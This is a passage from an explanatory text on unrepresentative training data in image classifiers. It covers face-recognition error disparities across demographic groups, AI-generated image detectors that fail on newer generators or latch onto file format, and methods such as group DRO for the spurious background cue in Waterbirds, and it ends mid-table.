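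The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition programs with photographs that it keeps secret from developers. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed how one program's false match rate varied by country of birth among men aged 20 to 35. The program used a single threshold, nominally set to allow one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana.

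Either rate may sound negligible, but a camera at a stadium might compare each visitor with a whole list of wanted people. If *m* is the false match rate and *N* the number of people on the list, the chance of at least one false match is about

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

For a list of 1,000 young men born in the same country as the visitor, this is about 4% for the Polish visitor and 48% for the Ghanaian one. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, and some search programs work differently.

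NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports direct measurements from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. In one example, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The database had 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave East Asian women 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within their own group. Dividing by 3.4 to adjust for this still leaves a ratio of about 60.

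The gap between groups varies widely from program to program, however. After a similar adjustment, one program's false match rate was about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women, while another's was four times as high. In 2019, NIST found that some search programs did not produce many more false matches for particular groups, and that these programs were also among the most accurate. So developers do not necessarily have to accept lower accuracy to treat groups more equally.

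NIST finds more false matches among women, among Asian and African faces, and among the old and the very young, with exceptions. Rates of missed matches differ much less between groups. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration between continents, so its figures are not direct estimates for, say, Black and White Americans.

Missed matches and false matches seem to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photography. They can happen when dark skin gets too little light, when fair skin gets too much, or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches occur even with excellent portraits. They become more common when a program gives unusually high similarity scores to different people from the same group, which can happen if its training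 pictures included too few people from that group for it to learn how to tell them apart.

Buolamwini and Gebru cite an older finding that supports this explanation. Face recognition systems developed in Western countries tended to do better on Western faces, and those developed in Asia on Asian faces. If one group's faces were simply harder to tell apart, both sets of systems should have struggled with the same group. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether the pattern also held for gender classification, but a collection of faces from Africa and Europe could hardly test this.

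Who a false match harms depends on how the program is used. Nearly everyone boarding an aircraft has a ticket, so most comparisons should produce a match. Almost no one entering a stadium is on a watchlist, so false matches there fall on innocent people, more often those in groups with high false match rates. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This protects that group, but a higher threshold also makes the program miss more real matches.

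### Photographs from a few parts of the world

Collections of objects and scenes can also be narrow, since people in different places cook, dress and build differently. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues examined ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection of labelled photographs. Both appeared to over-represent America and Europe, and classifiers trained on them performed very differently on images from different places.

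Large image collections are expensive to make, so developers rely on a small number of free ones. Many classifiers can therefore share the same gaps, even when their developers never worked together.

In an invented example, a classifier for household objects is trained on pictures labelled "stove", nearly all of which show gas or electric cookers. It recognises 95% of those cookers but only 40% of clay stoves. It would correctly identify the stove in about 94% of homes in a city where 2% have clay stoves, but in only 62% of homes in a region where 60% have them.

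In a case like this, household income is worth checking as well as country. Clay stoves may be common in poor homes and rare in rich ones a few streets away. A collection with pictures from every country could therefore still leave them out if most of the pictures came from wealthier homes, and counting photographs by country would not reveal the omission.

Lower accuracy in a region may have causes other than missing examples. Pictures from poorer homes may be darker or show more objects at once. The people who wrote the list of labels may have had only one kind of stove in mind, or the person checking the answers may not recognise the object. To separate these explanations, researchers could photograph both kinds of stove in the same kitchens with the same camera, and have local people check the labels. They could then retrain the classifier with more pictures of clay stoves and see whether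 its accuracy on those photographs improved.

### Skin colour in medical photographs

A gap in the training pictures is particularly dangerous in medicine, because a patient may not know that the program has made a mistake. Buolamwini and Gebru discuss a 2017 classifier that detected melanoma as accurately as experts. They point out that nobody can measure how well such a classifier works on different kinds of skin unless the test photographs have labels for features such as colour, thickness and hair.

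The classifier for early and invasive melanomas described earlier was trained mostly on patients with fair skin. Its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on others, and a few darker-skinned patients in the test set would be too few to show this reliably. If there were ten with invasive melanoma and the classifier detected nine, its true detection rate for such patients could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

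A useful test would need far more patients with dark skin, and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses for all of them. If doctors had diagnosed the lesions by eye and were less used to seeing disease on dark skin, some of the classifier's apparent mistakes might be the doctors' errors. The researchers would also have to compare patients with similar cancers. If the dark-skinned patients had rarer or less typical cancers, the classifier might do worse on them even if skin colour made no difference.

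### What extra pictures can achieve

If the errors come from having too few examples, the obvious remedy is to collect more from the missing groups. Training methods can instead give extra weight to the few pictures already available, but this can't add a kind of stove or face that the sample lacks.

Collecting more pictures of every group is a poor way to make up for a shortage of one. Suppose the program with 97.3% accuracy learned from 95,000 pictures of the larger group and 5,000 of the smaller one. Assume that it learns about each group separately, and that a group's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of pictures, so quadrupling the pictures halves the error rate. The developer can afford 15,000 more pictures.

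| Where the extra pictures go | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pictures | 99.0% | 65.0% | 97.3% |
| All to the larger group | 99.1% | 65.0% | 97.4% |
| All to the smaller group | 99.0% | 82.5% | 98.2% |

In this example, the smaller group gains most from added pictures of its own members. These also raise the overall score more than pictures of the larger group would, because the larger group already has so many. Real classifiers won't follow such a simple rule, since some of what they learn from one group helps with another. The gain would also be much smaller if poor lighting were the main cause of the errors.

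Adding pictures can also introduce new shortcuts. If all the extra pictures of darker-skinned women came from one website that supplied no pictures of men, the program could learn to recognise the website, much as a classifier can learn to recognise mugshots instead of criminals. Although the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was only a test, it is a good model for collecting training pictures in this respect, because each parliament supplied portraits of both men and women.

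## Outdated samples and the detection of AI-generated images

A collection of pictures that covers everything a classifier needs today can have gaps a year later. This happens unusually fast with detectors of AI-generated images, because the pictures they must recognise change whenever a company releases a new generator, the program that makes the pictures.

A detector of AI-generated images is an ordinary classifier with two labels. Developers gather real photographs, make or download generated pictures of similar subjects, and train a network to tell them apart. If the subjects match, the network has to learn finer differences. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes some of these. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading generators until about 2021, enlarge small grids of numbers into a full picture, which leaves a faint, regular pattern. Diffusion models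 start from random noise and remove it in steps. They leave different traces, which vary more from one model to the next, so detectors that had worked on almost any GAN often did badly on images from diffusion models.

### Training on old generators and testing on new ones

*GenImage* is a public collection of pictures from eight generators. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) lists results for established detectors trained on pictures from only one of them, a diffusion model called ADM. One detector, PatchFor, made no mistakes when the test fakes also came from ADM, but it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when they came from Stable Diffusion.

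A detector can therefore be perfect on one generator and useless on another, but this doesn't show that age is the reason. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training on older generators and testing on newer ones, because detectors in use encounter newer generators. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) added generators to the training data in order of release and tested on later ones. *AI-GenBench* (2025) does the same on a larger scale, with 5,000 pictures from each of 36 generators.

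In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) tested detectors on pictures from a newer generator than the ones used in training. They trained the detectors on 105,000 pictures, a third of them by human artists and the rest by two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the test, they used software to describe 10,000 other human artworks and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generate pictures from the descriptions, so the fakes resembled the real artworks in subject and style. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on human pictures and its accuracy on generated ones.

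| Pretrained network | Old generators | New generator | New fakes missed | Human art wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 8.2% |

Almost all the errors were missed fakes. On average, the study's five detectors caught 76% of imitation Japanese woodblock prints but only 34% of imitation Realist pictures.

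The best detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.97, much less than its accuracy did. The detector still scored most new fakes higher than most human artworks, but many of the fakes scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. The developers could have chosen one without any pictures from the new generator, by checking how many human artworks it would flag.

### Fakes from social media and from the newest generators

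Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes, on social media or through a free checking website. They tested three open-source detectors on these images. The detectors had AUCs of 0.94, 0.98 and 0.99 on the test pictures from their original publications, but 0.56, 0.53 and 0.52 on the new collection.

The best commercial detector was 82% accurate, with an AUC of 0.90. Labeling every picture fake would have been about 63% accurate. The detector was right about 99% of the pictures it labeled fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

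The old and new pictures differed in more than age. People often submitted images because they couldn't judge them by eye, which made the collection harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed. The researchers also kept only images with realistic faces, while the detectors' original tests included general photographs from ImageNet and similar collections.

A newer comparison, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026), includes recent generators from OpenAI (GPT-Image-2) and Google (Nano Banana Pro). These are some of the AUCs.

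| Detector | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Average, 14 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| SPAI | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| SIDA | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| B-Free | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| FOX | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

RINE's 0.29 means it usually rated a GPT-Image-2 picture as more likely to be real than an actual photograph. But newer generators weren't always harder to detect. SIDA did worst on DALL-E 2, the oldest generator in the table, and B-Free had trouble with only one of the two newest. The researchers also used different real photographs for the most recent generators, which may explain part of the drop in scores. FOX, their own detector, did best on average.

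An old sample can even be good enough to detect images from newer generators. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses the output of a pretrained network. Trained on 45,000 pictures from older collections, it was 99.9% accurate on ten newer generators. When the researchers trained it only on a newer collection, it still caught nearly all the fakes but did much worse on modern, high-quality photographs. So the real photographs used to train a detector can also be unrepresentative of those it is later used on.

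*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on images from posts on the social network X that users had described as misleading in Community Notes. Several detectors became steadily worse over time at telling the AI-generated images from authentic ones. The labels came from the notes and an AI model, and agreed with manual checks for 91% of a sample of AI-generated images. The dataset can't include fakes that nobody suspected, so the detectors may have missed even more of the fakes in circulation.

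### A perfect score on older fakes

Companies sometimes advertise much better results. Biometric Update's *Facia declares breakthrough deepfake detection scores* reports that Facia, which sells a detector, claimed 100% accuracy on five public collections. One of them, Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge, had 2,100 videos altered with eight techniques that Facia called "older". On the company's own collection of 3,430 synthetic images from 13 AI tools, the detector was 89.01% accurate, so it made about 377 mistakes.

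The perfect scores may be genuine, since other detectors have also done extremely well on old collections. But it is unclear whether Facia trained its detector on pictures from the same public sources. If it did, these were internal tests. The 89.01% may be only a hit rate, like Faception's figures for attackers and poker players, so buyers would also need to know how often the detector flags real photographs as AI-generated at the same threshold.

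### The file format as a cue

Detectors can also learn differences unrelated to how a generator works, such as file format. Most photographs online are JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail, leaving slight distortions. PNGs keep every pixel exactly. In GenImage, the real pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs. Grommelt and colleagues found the same kind of difference in all six collections they compared, including the one Epstein and colleagues had used. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also warns about this problem.

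To find out whether detectors used this cue, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test fakes as JPEGs. Even light compression lowered average accuracy to 54%, because the detectors now classified most fakes as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying the generators' traces, so the researchers also tested a detector trained on fakes from Midjourney, a commercial generator, on real portraits that had never been compressed. It classified 80% of the portraits as real before compression, 95% after light compression and all of them after heavy compression. These portraits contained no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

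Picture size was another cue. Each generator in GenImage makes square pictures of one size, while real photographs vary in size and shape. Detectors tended to do worst on real photographs that were close in size to the fakes they had learned from. One reason may be that the detector shrinks every picture to the same size before classifying it, and stronger shrinking leaves stronger traces.

This could explain much of PatchFor's strange record. It was at least 98% accurate on GLIDE and VQDM, two generators besides ADM, and at most 51% accurate on the other five. GLIDE and VQDM are the only others in the collection whose pictures are the same size as ADM's, 256 pixels square. Size fits the scores better than age does, though the match doesn't prove that PatchFor used it.

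Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. They did this for three generators and tested each detector on pictures from all eight.

| Network | Average accuracy, original training pictures | Average accuracy, matched training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points even though matching the pictures had reduced the training set from about 320,000 to 75,000. The researchers also changed how they cropped the pictures and compressed the PNG test images, so matching size and compression may not account for the whole gain. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion did about seven points worse on Wukong, a generator whose pictures are the same size, probably because the detectors could no longer use size as a clue.

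The real photographs came from ImageNet, but Stable Diffusion had been trained on another collection, LAION, so a detector could still learn to tell the two collections' styles apart. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced B-Free, which addresses this by generating each fake from a real photograph, so that both show nearly the same thing.

### Slower changes, and a fall without ageing

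Most things that people photograph change more slowly than image generators do. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of seven datasets that change naturally over time, includes portraits from American school yearbooks. A classifier trained to tell boys from girls in older portraits does worse on later ones. The benchmark also includes dated satellite images, in which land use changes over the years.

Faces have hardly changed over these decades, but hairstyles have. Suppose 98% of boys in the older portraits have short hair and 90% of girls have long hair. With equal numbers of boys and girls, a rule that uses only hair length is right 94% of the time. If only 60% of boys in later portraits have short hair, and girls' hair is unchanged, the same rule is right 75% of the time. The old portraits were a fair sample of their own period, when hair length was a good cue.

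*TiC-CLIP* (2023) compares models trained on earlier and later captioned pictures from the web. An older model did worse than more recent ones at matching pictures with captions from after its training data ended, although they did about equally well on standard tests. Those tests used old pictures, so they could not have revealed the problem. However, the models were trained on different collections as well as data from different years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

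Classifiers can score lower on newly collected pictures even if nothing has changed over time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers still scored lower on it than on the original, which the researchers attributed mainly to the new pictures being slightly harder.

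As with the snow rule, a different mix of pictures is enough to change a classifier's score. If a classifier gets 95% of easy pictures right and 50% of hard ones, raising the share of hard ones from 20% to 40% lowers its score from 86% to 77%. To separate the effect of the pictures' age from that of their difficulty, the same people could select one set from 2015 and another from 2025 by the same rules, then compare the classifier's scores on the two.

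### Appearance, frequency and meaning

The remedy for an outdated sample depends on what has changed. If the appearance of a class has changed, developers need new pictures. A classifier that learned "telephone" from photographs taken in 1995 may not recognise a smartphone, just as a detector may not recognise a picture from a new image generator.

A class can become more common without changing in appearance. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes about AI-generated images on X had become steadily more frequent, with surges around the release of popular generators. As fakes become more common, a larger share of the images that the same detector flags are actually fake.

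Developers can correct for a change in frequency without training the detector again, provided that its scores are reliable probabilities and they know the new share of fakes:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a fake in use / odds of a fake in training)

For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake pictures might give a picture a 90% chance of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of the pictures it checks in use are fake, the odds that any one of them is fake are 1 to 19 before the detector's result is considered. Multiplying the two odds gives corrected odds of 9 to 19, or about a 32% chance that the picture is fake.

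The meaning of a label can also change while the pictures stay the same. Some AI editing programs redraw an entire photograph when a user asks for one small change, such as recolouring a horse's tail. A platform that used "AI-generated" only for wholly invented scenes might later include these edits. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues labelled face-swaps "fake" only if they dated from after 2023, because most recent ones involve AI. They labelled older ones "unknown" and left them out. When a definition changes, someone has to relabel the old pictures, or adding new ones would give the classifier contradictory examples.

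### What retraining fixes and what it costs

Periodic retraining helps most when the appearance of a class has changed, but it can make a detector worse on generators it used to handle well. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained several older detectors on a recent collection. RINE's average AUC on the 14 generators rose from 0.64 to 0.88, while B-Free's fell slightly. B-Free's AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.83 on GPT-Image-1.5, a recent generator, but fell from 1.00 to 0.82 on Adobe's Firefly and from 1.00 to 0.91 on Stable Diffusion 2.

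Keeping the old pictures in the training set should reduce such losses. But *EvoKnow* (2026) points out that developers must then store a growing collection and train on it repeatedly. They can save some computation by continuing from the existing weights, which lowered the loss faster than training from scratch in *TiC-CLIP*'s experiments.

Retraining a detector on a few new examples may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues retrained their three open-source image detectors on 60% of their collection, roughly 1,200 images, and tested them on the rest. One detector's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.73, but the other two reached only 0.56.

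Retraining a detector prepares it only for the generators in the new data. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated scientific figures from two generators. Detectors trained on figures from one generator often failed on figures from the other. After training on both, the best detector averaged 95.58% accuracy, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on a third.

Developers then have to check that the new version is better, which an internal test may not show. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three ways of adapting the same pretrained network, all with an internal AUC of 0.999. On images from another collection of generators, their average AUCs ranged from 0.950 to 0.997. The best detector was chosen from versions saved during training because it did best on a separate set of outside images. Developers also need to match file formats and sizes in the new data,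 or the retrained detector may learn the same shortcut again.

### Noticing the problem before labels arrive

A team running a detector usually learns late, if at all, whether an image was AI-generated. Chrysidis and colleagues report that the first note on an AI-generated image typically appeared nearly 12 hours after the post. Raters agreed on a note for only about three in ten of these posts.

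The team can watch the detector's own scores, which are available immediately. The simplest check is the share of pictures it flags, but this can stay level while the detector fails. Suppose 20% of pictures are fake at first, all from old generators. At the error rates that Thakur and colleagues measured, their best detector would flag 20.2% of all pictures. If everyone then switched to the new generator and fakes rose to 35% of the total, it would flag 20.0%, even though it now missed 43% of the fakes.

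The distribution of scores would give a better warning than the share of pictures flagged. On the old generators, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The new fakes' scores were more spread out and shifted towards "human". A growing number of scores in the middle is therefore a reason to investigate, even if the share of flagged pictures stays the same. But this check would miss a new generator whose pictures all scored close to 0.

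Another check is to train a second classifier to tell this month's pictures from the original training pictures. If it does no better than guessing, the team has found no sign of a change. A better score may have a harmless cause, such as a new phone camera, so someone still has to look at the pictures it most confidently classifies as new. Labelling a small random sample each month would also help, because it would include pictures nobody had reported. However, people may not be able to label the most convincing fakes.

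Teams that run detectors of AI-generated images have an advantage over most other teams because they can make their own labelled examples. When a new generator comes out, they can give it descriptions of real photographs, save the results in the same format and size as the originals, and test the detector the same day. Thakur and colleagues needed an average of 3.2 seconds per picture, so their 10,000 fakes took about nine hours of computing. Making examples is harder with some commercial generators because, as Epstein and colleagues note, they are not publicly available for automatic use.

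## Why training settles on the easy cue, and what repairs achieve

Developers can sometimes remove a spurious cue before training, for example by giving real and generated pictures the same file format. Otherwise they have to change the training itself, and it helps to know why ordinary training favours cues such as snow or a source tag. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which they know the cue and how often it misleads.

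### Birds pasted onto backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

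| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The researchers weighted each combination's accuracy by its share of the training pictures so that the average would reflect the training mixture.

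A ResNet-50, a common network design, trained from pretrained weights, labelled every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network's mistakes on that group lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. The network must have used the bird as well as the background, since a rule that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

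### How the pull on the network fades

Developers usually train a classifier with two labels on the logistic loss. Let *m* be the score for the right label minus the score for the wrong one. The network's probability for the right label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the loss is −log *p*. A small increase in *m* lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*. We can think of this as the picture's pull on the network, because the adjustment to each weight is proportional to 1 − *p* times that weight's effect on *m*.

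Before training, *p* is about 0.5, so each picture has a pull of about 0.5, and all 4,795 together have about 2,400. Suppose the network then learns the background and gives the right label a probability of 98% on the 4,555 pictures where the background matches the bird. Each of these now has a pull of only 0.02, or about 91 in total. Learning the bird would still reduce their loss slightly, but they now pull the network only weakly toward doing so.

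On each of the 240 exceptions, a network that relies on the background gives the wrong label a probability of 98%, so each has a pull of 0.98 and together they have a pull of 235. Learning to recognise the bird would fix these mistakes. But a ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, so it can also fix them by memorising the 240 pictures from accidental details, such as the shape of a branch. Their pull then fades too, and training ends without errors even if the network hasn't learned what a duck looks like.

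Until the network memorises the exceptions, they also limit how much it relies on the background. A network that could use only the background would settle at a probability of 95%, where the opposing pulls on the background's weight cancel (4,555 × 0.05 ≈ 240 × 0.95). Once the exceptions are memorised, they no longer offset the other examples, so the probability can rise to 98% or more.

Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this sequence. After one pass through the training pictures, the network correctly classified 7.1% of the training pictures in the worst group and 6.7% of new pictures from that group. After 300 passes, it correctly classified all of the training pictures and 60.0% of the new ones. The low early accuracy may partly reflect the rarity of waterbirds, since a network that has learned little else will tend to label pictures "landbird". The later improvement on new pictures shows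 that the network did more than memorise.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured the fading pull more directly, using a classifier trained to recognise toxic online comments instead of pictures. For comments where the spurious cue gave the right answer, the adjustment each comment produced in the classifier quickly shrank almost to zero. For comments where it didn't, the adjustment started large and shrank later. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), whom Li and colleagues cite for this mechanism, called it gradient starvation.

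### Why the easy cue wins

The fading pull explains why a network may stop learning after it finds one good cue, but not why it finds the background first. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks have an extreme simplicity bias, meaning they may rely entirely on a simple cue even when a more complex one predicts the label equally well.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) re-examined this with the same kind of picture. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. If both halves always match the label in training, the network learns only the digit and gets every picture wrong when the two halves disagree.

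Shah and colleagues had tested only this perfect correlation, where a network could ignore the bottom half and still classify every training picture correctly. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the digit misleading in 1% or 5% of training pictures, the networks learned the bottom half well. A few exceptions can therefore be enough to weaken the bias towards simple cues.

A classifier can use the background even when the bird alone would be enough to classify every training picture. Li and colleagues cite work by Nagarajan and colleagues, among others, that attributes this to a preference for large margins. A linear classifier adds up weighted cues. With long training on the logistic loss, it approaches the solution that gets every training picture right by a given margin with the smallest possible weights.

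An invented example shows how this favours the background. Give the bird cue a strength of 1, and the background a strength of 2 because it fills more of the picture. Each exception also has accidental details, with a strength of 10, that appear in no other picture. The classifier has a weight *b* for the bird, *s* for the background and *d* for the details of each of *k* exceptions. It must give every training picture a score of 1 for the right label:

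- ordinary pictures: b + 2s = 1
- exceptions: b − 2s + 10d = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *d* = 0.4*s*. The sum of squared weights is b² + s² + kd², and it is smallest when

s = 4 / (10 + 0.32k)

The example assumes there are too many ordinary pictures for memorising them to be worthwhile. The classifier hasn't memorised the details of a new exception, so the exception gets a score of *b* − 2*s*. If that score is negative, the classifier gives the wrong label.

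| Exceptions in training | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

In every row, the bird predicts the label perfectly and the classifier makes no mistakes in training. With five exceptions in the training set, it still gets new exceptions wrong, because memorising five pictures takes less weight than doing without the background. With a hundred, memorising takes more weight, so the classifier relies on the bird instead.

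This argument doesn't apply if training stops early or penalises large weights strongly enough that the classifier no longer gets every training picture right. But preventing memorisation alone doesn't solve the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues added such a penalty to ordinary training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every picture, and getting the rare ones wrong raised the average loss very little.

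### Bird features that the network underuses

If the pull fades so early, the network might know little about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on four versions of Waterbirds, then testing them on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, usual test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
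| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the others did. It had learned features that distinguish the birds, but a misleading background outweighed them.

These networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may already have had useful bird features. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found similar results on the pictures with digits without using pretrained weights. They fitted a logistic regression to a late layer's output, using pictures in which the two halves matched only half the time. In two of the three kinds of picture, the regression could classify the bottom half well even when the original network had relied entirely on the digit. The exception was cars and trucks, the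 hardest pair.

The network in the bottom row of the table was trained only on grey, so it could not learn in that training which background goes with which bird. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual pictures was only 75.2%. An unfamiliar background can apparently lower worst-group accuracy a lot without a learned shortcut, so a low score may not be evidence of one.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. For example, a duck might add 2 to the "waterbird" score while a forest subtracts 3, giving a total of −1 and the wrong answer, "landbird". Reducing the background's influence to a third would raise the total to 1 and correct the answer, without the network having to learn anything new about ducks.

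Their repair, deep feature reweighting, does this by retraining only the last layer. The earlier layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the new last layer as a logistic regression fitted to a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so giving it much weight would not improve the fit.

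Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard tests, and takes only minutes even for large networks trained on ImageNet. It works much better with pictures the network hasn't trained on. Those pictures also need to include enough exceptions, which may be hard to find.

Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important features this way. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard tests. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the method's reach when they call it "sufficient" in their title.

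### Training for the worst group

Instead of repairing a finished network, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for about 1%. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ* = arg min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and *L*_g is the average loss on the training pictures in group *g*.

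Always training on the single worst group can make the process unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' program gives each group a weight *q*_g and adjusts it gradually:

new q_g ∝ q_g × e^(η × L_g)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and the program rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25. Three have a loss of 0.1, and the fourth has a loss of 2. With η = 0.5, a simplified step that updates all four at once raises the fourth group's weight to 0.46 and lowers the others to 0.18 each. The network then trains on the reweighted loss, and the cycle repeats.

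A network that has memorised its training pictures has almost no loss in any group, so the method has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with either a much stronger penalty on large weights or training for only one pass through the pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
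| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the pictures | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, but only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. With the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 37.8% for ordinary training and rose to 86.7% for group DRO.

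Small groups tend to do worse on new pictures than on training pictures, so the researchers also tried adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* pictures. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. When used with the strong penalty, this addition raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A much simpler repair is to train the network on pictures from each group equally often. Each picture of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after choosing good settings for each.

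| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds, and group DRO's lead over it was only about two standard errors. But on a text task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

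Both repairs lowered average accuracy on the original mixture. If 95% of the birds to be classified have the usual background, and all mistakes are equally serious, the ordinary network is the better choice. The repaired networks are better if the backgrounds change, or if mistakes on the rare groups matter more.

### Using early mistakes to find the exceptions

Group DRO and equal sampling both require a group label for every training picture. Just Train Twice is meant to work without these labels. It trains an ordinary network for a short time, finds the training pictures with high loss, and shows those more often to a second network.

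Training of the first network has to stop before it memorises the exceptions. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, the network would have misclassified about 93% of the worst group's training pictures after one pass and none by the end of training. A picture with a high loss doesn't necessarily break the spurious link, since it may just be blurred or wrongly labelled.

Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with Learning from Failure. Learning from Failure trains two networks together, one of them deliberately biased, and uses the biased one to find pictures to emphasize when training the other. All the networks were trained from scratch, so the figures can't be compared with those for the pretrained networks above.

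| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
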